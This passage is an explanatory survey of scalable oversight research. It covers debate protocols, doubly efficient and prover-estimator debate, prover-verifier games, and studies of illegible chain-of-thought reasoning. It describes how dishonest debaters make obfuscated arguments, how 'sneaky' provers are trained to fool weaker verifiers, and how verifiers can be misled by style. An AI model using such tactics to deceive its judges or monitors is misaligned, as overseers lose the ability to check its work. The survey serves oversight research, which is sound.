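If the hypothesis is right, a judge could reasonably expect a newly trained model to organise information much as known models do, and the agreement between the judge's expectations and the model's language could be well above $2^{-64}$. But these methods need access to the embeddings, which a judge with black-box access may not have. They also match models' representations of ordinary inputs, so they would not reveal an arbitrary string that a helper requires before it answers.

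## What AI oversight protocols assume and what they cost the judge

Language models reply in English, so their developers seldom have to search for an interpreter. But a reply may be too long or too hard for people to check. A model might write a 300-page contract, which its developers need to evaluate, both to decide whether to use it and to train the model further. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Several proposed solutions borrow from interactive proofs, with a person as the judge and one or two AI models as helpers.

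### Two helpers that argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two models to argue against each other. Both models answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's errors.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one branch. A debater loses if it drops its line of argument and suggests Hawaii instead.

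Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can settle every question in PSPACE. Their proof is much simpler than the one for a single helper. It starts from the same kind of formula, in which "there exists" and "for every" alternate. One debater picks the values for "there exists", the other picks the values for "for every", and the judge evaluates the result without needing coin flips or polynomials.

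Counting primes illustrates this. Suppose one debater, the proposer, claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6. The judge asks how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15. The proposer has to misstate at least one of these numbers, and answers 4 and 3. The other debater, the challenger, points to the second range, which contains only 11 and 13. The proposer now claims 2 primes from 8 to 11 and 1 from 12 to 15, and the challenger points to the first range. After two more splits, the proposer has to defend the claim that 9 is prime, which the judge can check.

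For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, 200 splits are enough, and the judge only has to do additions and test one number. But the debaters need to know the counts, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take about $2^{100}$ steps to find them. Debate also relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment.

### Why human judgement calls for a second helper

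A single helper can prove every answer in PSPACE to a polynomial-time judge. A second helper becomes useful when the task involves human judgement. For example, whether a contract clause is fair depends on what people would say about it. The judge can ask a person but cannot write that person's judgement as a formula, so theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions.

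The sum-check protocol does not work with such a black box, because the judge has to evaluate the formula at numbers such as 10. A person can say whether a clause is fair, but cannot answer that question when one of its yes-or-no details has the value 10. In a debate, the judge evaluates the formula only at yes-or-no values, so the proof still works if the formula contains questions that a person has to answer.

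A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The theorem about debate relativises, unlike IP = PSPACE. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that results on interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

### Doubly efficient debate

Real models cannot do exponential amounts of work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater does only slightly more work than the task itself requires, and the judge does far less. The dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power. The main protocol has five steps:

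1. All parties agree on instructions for the task, including the points at which it needs human judgement.
2. The proposer carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Where they call for human judgement, it predicts what a person would say.
3. The challenger accepts this record or names one step that it considers wrong.
4. The judge reads that step and the few earlier entries on which it depends. If the step is a human judgement, the judge asks a person.
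5. The challenger wins if the step is wrong, and otherwise the proposer wins.

If the proposer's final answer is false, the record must contain a wrong step. An honest challenger can find it by following the same instructions and looking for the first line where the two records differ. If every step is right, the challenger has no error to point to.

For a task of $T$ steps, an honest debater needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps. The judge's time grows only with $\log T$ and the length of a single question, and the number of human judgements is constant. For example, the challenger needs only 20 bits to name any step in a million-step record.

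The judge saves this much work because the rules allow cross-examination, where the parties can question separate copies of a debater that don't see each other's answers. With a language model, this only requires deleting the earlier messages before asking again. Without cross-examination, the proposer states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through the task, and the challenger chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until a single step remains. The judge's time then also grows with the memory the task needs.

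The same method works when the model must devise its own plan, as long as the instructions explain how to check the plan. In training, only the judge's questions go to real people, because the debaters predict human answers from what they have learned. Once the model is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers trust the proposer's answer without consulting anyone, unless the challenger objects.

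People do not always agree, so a second version of the protocol treats each human answer as random, with a fixed probability of "yes". A proposer could then change the final result considerably by misstating a million probabilities by one in a million each, although no single step would look wrong. The protocol therefore applies only to tasks with limited sensitivity, meaning that changing each answer's probability by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most about $K\delta$, for some constant $K$.

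In one example, a model reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and the proposer states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a flaw in one study. The debaters jointly draw a random number, which neither can control alone, to decide whether to record "flaw" or "no flaw". If the challenger objects to the probability, the judge asks many people and checks whether about three quarters of them find a flaw.

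The number of people needed grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the task. Even so, with the constants in the published protocol and $K = 1$, the judge would need about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. These constants keep the proof simple, and a tighter analysis might show that far fewer answers are enough.

More fundamentally, the proposer has to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check if they had enough time. The method also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgement on any question that comes up.

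### How much of a debate the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits it reads. The debate query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must read to decide the problem correctly against any dishonest debater. Both debaters have unlimited computing power.

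Suppose a circuit of $s$ gates computes the answer, and each gate combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs, which is

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For about a million gates, this comes to 23 bits, of which 20 are the gate's number.

This method also works for harder problems with no known small circuit. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. The proposer then writes out the computation that the judge would have done to decide the winner, and the challenger points to an error in it. The judge checks only one gate of this computation, so $s$ is now the size of the judge's circuit. The judge can therefore settle every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input.

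Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this is close to the minimum. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, and each value can lead it to read a different position next, so a judge that reads at most $k$ bits can reach fewer than $2^k$ positions in total. If the answer can depend on any of the $n$ input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least $\log_2 n$ bits. A judge that tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time can save no more than about three bits.

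In the paper, the judge reads around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem is, which is near the lower bound. If the judge's circuit has $n^2$ gates, the upper bound is 43 bits, which is still very little to read. But these counts don't include the work of understanding what the bits mean, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the bound holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

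### One helper under stricter conditions

Debate depends on two models of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic and ask what a judge can do with a single helper and access to human judgement.

No method with one helper works for every task. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are, and one is bad. In a debate, the challenger names the bad clause, but a judge whose only helper is dishonest has to find it alone, and ten random checks have only a 1 percent chance of finding it. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that rules out efficient proofs for all tasks of this kind.

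A single helper is enough if the task is robust, which means that the result stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers change. The most efficient protocol then works as follows:

1. The helper carries out the task and lists every question for human judgement together with its answer.
2. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can later reveal single entries but can no longer change them.
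3. It proves, with an established cryptographic method, that the listed answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The judge picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, has the helper reveal them, and puts the same questions to people.
5. The judge accepts if all the answers match.

If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the listed answers are wrong, the result is still right because the task is robust. If more are wrong, the random checks will probably find an error. When $\varepsilon$ is 5 percent, the judge asks 40 questions, and a list with more errors than that passes with a probability of about 13 percent. Three independent runs reduce this to about 0.2 percent. The judge asks the same number of questions whether the list has a thousand entries or a million.

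This protocol is sound only against helpers that cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against helpers with unlimited computing power, but it takes the judge longer. In both versions, the honest helper needs only polynomial time.

They argue that robustness is natural for human judgement, since people make mistakes anyway, and that asking several people or rephrasing a question can make many tasks robust. But repetition doesn't help in the contract example. If 101 people assess each clause, a helper can hide the bad clause by misreporting 51 of 101,000 answers, an even smaller fraction than one in 1,000. Asking more people protects against chance errors but doesn't stop the helper from lying about the single clause that decides the result.

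The other condition is that a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers. The judge can then ask about values other than 0 and 1, as in the sum-check protocol. The helper commits to one polynomial for its questions and another for the answers, and the judge compares them at a random point with a single question to the oracle. This can work for a database, because a standard method extends any table of entries to a low-degree polynomial, but not for a person, who has no answers at points other than 0s and 1s.

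### Flaws that nobody can find

In doubly efficient debate, an honest challenger can find the wrong step by redoing the task. This does not work in the original debate protocol, where the proposer can keep splitting claims into smaller ones instead of writing out the whole argument. This freedom lets the proposer make an obfuscated argument, in which some step must be wrong, but every step looks sound and neither debater can find the error without a lot of computation.

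Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. The proposer falsely claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding a false claim would amount to factoring the number, and the security of a widely used encryption scheme depends on nobody being able to do that. If the challenger guesses, the proposer splits the chosen range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After a few hundred rounds, the challenger has almost no chance of having guessed right every time.

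Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 in *Debate update*, which offers a similar example only as a simplified illustration. The concern came from debates between people in ordinary language. The dishonest side could often create such situations, which looked much like honest play. The judge therefore cannot side with the proposer whenever the challenger fails to find a flaw. But if the judge sided with the challenger instead, it would reject many long arguments that are true.

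### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires the second debater, the estimator, to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, splits its claim into $q$ smaller ones, and the estimator states how likely the possible combinations of true and false claims are. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. The debaters repeat this process on that claim until the last round, when a person judges a claim directly. The prover gains points if an estimate is wrong in the direction it named and loses points if it named the wrong direction, with later rounds counting for more.

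In the large-number example, the estimator can assign each of the ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true, since exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Suppose the prover picks a claim, says that 90 percent is too low, and someone then checks the claim. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing by obfuscating.

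An honest prover does better because it knows the answers. If all ten claims are true and the estimator still gives each one 90 percent, the prover can gain 0.1 points with any of them. But this advantage is small and would be smaller still with a hundred claims. The protocol therefore guarantees the honest prover a gain only under two conditions:

- Provability: the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim that might come up.
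- Stability: if each smaller answer changes with a probability of at most $\epsilon$, the overall answer changes with a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is a fixed number.

For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn this result, so $\rho$ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study among those 50 is enough, so $\rho$ is 50. An argument that needs all of its $q$ parts to be true has a $\rho$ of $q$.

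A dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, because the estimator can still defend itself. But the judge may also reject true claims that have no stable argument.

The judge's share of the work is small, but the estimator's can be enormous. The proof gives the estimator on the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

calls to the prover's strategy, where $n$ is the length of the input, $d$ the number of rounds and $\eta$ the tolerated error in the average score. The factor $q\,2^{3q}$ is 128 for two smaller claims and about 10 billion for ten. The tolerated error must also be smaller than the honest prover's guaranteed gain of $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With $\rho = 4$ and ten rounds, that gain is about one four-millionth of a point.

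The main theorem in the paper's first version contained an error because the definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired theorem.

### Reservations about the estimator's defence

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being deceived simply by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. She pointed out that the stability condition excludes proofs that need every step to be correct. Irving agreed that the result did not settle how serious the problem is in practice.

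Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support a claim. They acknowledge that a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes debaters with similar knowledge, such as two copies of one model. A stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot answer. He also conceded that systematic bias in human judgement is a serious problem, because it can make the answer wrong even if the judge examines the whole argument.

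All these theorems describe debaters that play almost optimally, and training may not produce such debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists four things a developer would have to show: that training came close to the game's equilibrium, that a system at that equilibrium rarely makes mistakes, that the error rate will not rise while the system is in use, and that the remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable outcomes. A theorem about a debate protocol supports only the second claim.

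### Penalising fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace the estimates with random checks. The proposer splits its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The challenger uses the same measure $\rho$ to compute how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a smaller claim at random, favouring those on which the conclusion depends most, and the debate continues with that claim. After $d$ rounds, a person checks the last claim.

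Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 claims are then false, so a challenger who doesn't know which ones are false can pick one at random and has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. Over three such rounds, the challenger catches the lie with a probability of at least 1 in 64, and about 300 repetitions raise this to 99 percent. Checking everything would take $99^3$, or nearly a million, human judgements. If the proposer needed only 50 of the 99 studies to support the drug, the guaranteed chance of catching the lie over three rounds would fall to 1 in 125,000.

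In general, the debaters have to repeat the protocol about $\rho^d$ times, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The guarantee is stronger than in prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question instead of on average, and the honest strategy does not depend on what the opponent does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions. If the judge and the challenger together ask far fewer than $\rho^d$ questions, there is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion and that they are unlikely to ask about. The reasoning resembles the password argument, but the bound is exponential in the depth of the argument instead of the length of an interpreter. Doubly efficient debate does not contradict this bound, because although its judge needs only one human answer, its challenger has to work through the whole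 argument.

### Comparing the costs

In the table, $T$ is the number of steps in the task, $n$ is the length of the input, and $s$ is the number of gates in the judge's circuit. Constant factors are omitted unless shown.

| Protocol | Helpers | Honest helper's work | Judge's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Two, unlimited | Up to exponential | Polynomial time |
| Doubly efficient debate | Two; the honest one needs polynomial time | $T \log T$ steps | Time proportional to $\log T$ and the length of a question; constant number of human answers |
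| Debate measured in bits | Two, unlimited | No limit | $\log_2 s + 3$ bits read |
| One helper, robust task | One, unable to break the cryptography | Polynomial in the size of the task | Time of about $n + 1/\varepsilon$; $2/\varepsilon$ human answers per run |
| Prover-estimator debate | Two with similar knowledge | Estimator: $q\,2^{3q} n d^2/\eta^2$ calls to the prover | One human answer per debate, plus simple checks in each round |
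| Debate with a sensitivity limit | Two | Answers to $q$ smaller claims in each round | $\rho^d \log n$ human answers over all repetitions |

### The language these protocols take for granted

Every protocol in the table assumes that the judge and the helpers share a language and a set of rules, so that they read the question, the instructions and the numbering of the steps the same way. This assumption is often reasonable for models trained on human text and questioned in English, but none of the protocols would help a judge find a language it did not already know.

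A language gap is also more dangerous in a debate than in an interactive proof with one helper, where a misreading is very unlikely to make the judge accept a false claim. The judge in a debate relies on the challenger to expose false claims, so it must understand what the challenger says. Suppose a challenger finds an error at gate 12 and writes the gate number in binary as 1100. A judge that reads the digits in reverse order checks gate 3, finds nothing wrong and accepts the false claim.

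Juba and Sudan's search for an interpreter therefore cannot simply use debate as its check, because a wrong interpreter could prevent the honest side from making its case. The protocols of Chen and colleagues are more suitable if the helper can supply the proofs, because these protocols stay sound whatever the helper sends. Most wrong interpreters would fail at the cryptographic proof, before the judge asked anyone a question, but this would not shorten the search.

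The protocols also need a description of the task. Chen and colleagues leave open how to supervise a model on a task that the judge cannot describe. Barnes raises the related difficulty that a model may have learned things it cannot support with an argument people can understand. This difficulty would remain even if debaters could reliably expose obfuscated arguments. In an example she takes from Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, a model has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. It may translate a sentence with high confidence and still have no compact argument to give a judge who doesn't know the language.

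## What experiments with trained helpers and weaker judges show

In the theory, the honest helper follows a protocol designed for its judge. A trained model does whatever earned it rewards, and rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep its arguments checkable. Its judge may be a person in a hurry or a smaller model whose mistakes no theorem describes. Experiments can test whether training produces the helpers that the theorems assume, and how often weak judges accept false answers.

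### Correct solutions that people could not check

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths. In one question, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. When the researchers rewarded a large model only for the right final answer, its accuracy rose. But it began to work through each question in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct.

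The researchers then gave people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. The main study collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, each of whom saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors with the highly optimised solutions as with less optimised ones, and took longer to judge them. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model often got wrong, where accurate judgement matters most.

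To reverse this, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game, a training method that Cem Anil and colleagues had introduced in 2021. Each round has two stages:

1. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using questions with known answers.
2. A large prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

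Solutions from both roles go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that works once soon stops working, and the sneaky solutions became subtler. For the question about Shawna's father, an early one claimed that 5 times 9 is 36. A later one wrongly made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, then correctly multiplied 15 by 5 to get 75.

People judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately from round to round, until they did as well as with the original model's solutions. The prover never trained on human judgements. Its verifier was a small model that had used about a thousandth as much computation in its initial training, yet training the prover to convince it also made solutions easier for people to check. The method kept only half of the accuracy improvement that came from rewarding correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility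 tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60 percent for the model trained with this method and 80 percent for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

### A learned test is weaker than a proof

In an interactive proof, soundness holds against every possible helper, but Kirchner and colleagues could test the soundness of their verifiers only against attackers they had trained. In every round after the initial one, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation resisted three kinds of attack for 8,000 training steps each. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained vulnerable to two of them until round four. A longer or cleverer attack might have beaten either verifier.

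A verifier can also learn the wrong test. Under one version of the reward, the helpful and sneaky roles developed such different styles that a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that a verifier then learns to recognise the helpful style without checking any arithmetic. This cannot happen in the sum-check protocol, because the verifier's test comes from algebra and does not depend on style.

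The size gap between verifier and prover also mattered. Shrinking the verifier by another factor of ten made training unstable, and one solution to the question about Shawna's father gave a total of 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

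The method also needs questions with known answers, but a judge usually uses a helper because it lacks the answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope legibility will carry over from questions people can grade to questions people can't, but did not test this.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution, keeping the answer, so that a small verifier can check it. On 1,024 test questions, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the solver with its translator 56.9 percent. A single model that they trained with the ordinary game was right 22.3 percent of the time. The comparison may overstate the translator's benefit, because the single model had no room to reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee name as another possible cause of its low score.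 They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

This translator resembles an interpreter in Juba and Sudan's sense, but its task is easier because it translates between two models that both write English and is trained using the correct answers.

### Letting the judge ask questions

In these games, the prover sends one finished solution, as in a written proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) instead lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds. In theory, this expands the set of problems the verifier can check from NP to all of PSPACE.

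A prover and verifier provably form a valid interactive proof exactly when they reach an approximate equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first, the prover responds, and the score depends on the worst input. Ordinary training instead reduces the average error on a sample of inputs. A verifier with 99 percent average accuracy may still be wrong every time on one particular input, which violates soundness.

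Hammond and Adam-Day's simpler experiment used 10,000 graphs of about ten points each. The verifier had to decide whether two graphs were isomorphic, and they limited its network so that it could not do this reliably alone. When it could question the prover, it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. They describe a simple strategy that works here, in which the verifier picks a point in one graph and asks the prover for a matching point in the other. When the verifier only received a message, it could not use this strategy and gained nothing from the prover. The conversation helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to use the answers.

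In the harder experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its description. Half of the programs contained a bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. After eight rounds of training, verifiers that could question one or two provers were around 11 percent more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The verifier with two separate provers also had the fewest programs that it got wrong in all ten attempts.

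Part of this gain may have come from the training method. When the researchers changed the method to stop verifiers from rejecting too many programs, the verifier working alone also became much more accurate. The results support the premise that interaction can help a weak judge, but how much it helps on realistic tasks is still uncertain.

### Reasoning that drifts away from English

Many models now write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these traces, or have other models read them, to look for errors and signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the trace is in a language the judge can read, and training that rewards only the final answer does not ensure this.

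In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score the traces of five models on difficult questions in science, mathematics and visual reasoning. Scores for legibility, meaning whether a person could follow the text, ranged from 97 to almost 100 percent. Scores for coverage, meaning whether the text contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, ranged from 95 to 99 percent. These scores cover only correct answers and models that had no incentive to hide anything.

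Jose (2025) tested 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, with less reassuring results. DeepSeek's R1 and two other models often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. The illegible passages were useful to the models, since removing them made the answers considerably worse.

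Both studies tested R1, but one measured its legibility at 99 percent and the other found frequent gibberish. The post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports a rerun of Jose's R1 experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4 percent had scored above 7 in the original. Some of the gibberish may therefore have come from the way the original company ran the model. Another post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, reports that illegible reasoning was difficult to reproduce in open models and to detect with AI judges.

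Illegible reasoning has nevertheless appeared in leading models. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a passage that the evaluator METR found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. It includes the line "Ear illusions." shortly before the model turns to the final steps of its code. They measure a model's drift from human language as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

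Here $P(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the probability of each combination of reasoning and answer that people might write for the question $x$, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the model's probabilities. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, and grows without limit as the model's probability for something people might write approaches zero.

Sullivan and Koller prove that training on example solutions keeps the drift below a fixed limit, because the model has to match the examples. Rewarding only the final answer sets no limit, because the reward is the same whatever the reasoning looks like. They also prove that capping the drift lowers the best reward a model can reach.

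We can't tell from the last theorem how much accuracy a model would lose by keeping its reasoning readable. A model that reasons in plain English and almost never gives a wrong answer would also have enormous drift by the definition, because people do give wrong answers. Yet anyone could read its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller reply that on tasks where people usually fail, a model that wrote the usual faulty reasoning and then a correct answer must be using the words in a new sense.

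Their experiment is more informative. They trained three small models on grade-school maths, once with example solutions and once with rewards for right answers, and repeated each run five times. Other models then tried to guess the answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after training with rewards, while Qwen's showed almost no difference. About two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after its answer, so the improvement depended less on finding new ways of reasoning.

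The five reward-trained Llama runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than the example-trained runs were, and the same was true of the Gemma runs. Reasoning had apparently changed in a different way in each run, although all had started from the same model and used the same questions. This matters for the premise that judge and helper share a language, because if larger models behave in the same way, an interpreter for one training run may not work for the next. However, the models in the experiment had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their reasoning never became as strange as the passage from GPT-5.

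### Whether weaker models can use the reasoning

A strong model's opinion that people could follow a trace is indirect evidence about weak judges. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested weak judges directly in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Two small models received the beginning of each trace and had to finish the task. A trace scored higher the more often they succeeded, averaged over beginnings of different lengths.

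The most accurate of the 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last on this measure, and more accurate models tended to produce slightly less useful traces. Emmons and colleagues had given GPT-OSS-120B almost 100 percent for legibility and 97 percent for coverage, so a trace can look complete to a strong reader and still leave out steps that a weak reader needs.

Roytburg and colleagues then asked weak models to judge whether traces were correct. In some traces, a larger model had inserted an error and carried it through to the conclusion. Others contained the models' own mistakes on hard questions. The table gives results for three models on the mathematics questions. The judges' score combines the share of rejected traces that were wrong with the share of wrong traces they rejected, and a perfect score is 1.

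| Model that wrote the traces | Accuracy on all tasks | Rank for usefulness to weak models | Judges' score, inserted errors | Judges' score, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In mathematics, the traces that most helped weak models finish the task were also the easiest for them to check. In the logic puzzles, weak judges wrongly rejected fewer of the useful traces but did not catch more errors. In the science questions, a trace's usefulness made no difference to how well judges could check it once the researchers controlled for length. This may be because a judge can recompute a sum but cannot derive a chemistry fact it has never learned.

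The science result bears on the assumption that the judge can check each step. In doubly efficient debate, the judge can settle a dispute by checking one step of a long argument. If that step rests on a fact the judge doesn't know, pointing to the step isn't enough to let the judge check it. OpenAI writes in its work on monitoring that monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent it monitors.

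Different training can change the ranking. After accounting for correctness, Roytburg and colleagues found that reward models, which score answers during training, gave no extra credit for useful traces. Developers may therefore have produced hard-to-use reasoning unintentionally. The study shows only correlations, so it does not establish whether rewarding useful traces would make models easier to check.

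### Seventeen million lines in a language the judge knew

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It has far-reaching consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released it only as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

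Lean has a kernel, a relatively small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It rejects any proof with a wrong step, whether the error is accidental or deliberate, so the judge gets soundness without trusting Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. The kernel reads the whole proof, so it needs no coin tosses or questions.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

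- The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib is correct, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

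The last check matters because the judge has to trust its own program. A bug could make one kernel accept a false proof, but the same bug is unlikely to appear in several independently written checkers.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running his own checks on university computers. All 175,187 files compiled and passed Lean's kernel check. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors. The checks covered a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions as well. Rubinstein also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines that followed on 25 November.

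The judge's time here grew in proportion to the length of the proof. If the kernel took a millisecond for each of the 1,484,729 items, it would finish in about 25 minutes, and a proof twice as long would take about 50. By contrast, the time needed to search for an unknown password doubles with every extra bit. Shortening the proof cut its line count by a factor of more than 200, to 76,000, but neither version required the judge to search for an interpreter, because Claude had written the proof in a language that people had already designed and published.

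### What people still had to understand

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone had mistakenly defined the zeta function so that its only zeros were −2, −4, −6 and so on, the formal statement would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a short proof of it. In this case, people had settled the meaning in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement, as part of a larger project, well before anyone had a proof of it.

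The method takes people little effort because they only need to understand a few definitions to read the statement, whereas they would need to understand the whole argument to read the proof. However, it works only for claims that they can state formally, which excludes questions such as whether a contract clause is fair.

The checks do not show why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. The 265-page version of 22 November derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and some smaller results. It reduces the inequality to thirteen claims, none of which the guide itself proves outright. Mathematicians can thus be certain of the result while they are still working out the argument.

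On the day of the certification, another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. The draft was in ordinary mathematical prose and about 1/270 the length of the written versions of Alpöge's proof, but there was no kernel to check whether each step was valid.

### Unlocking a model by training it

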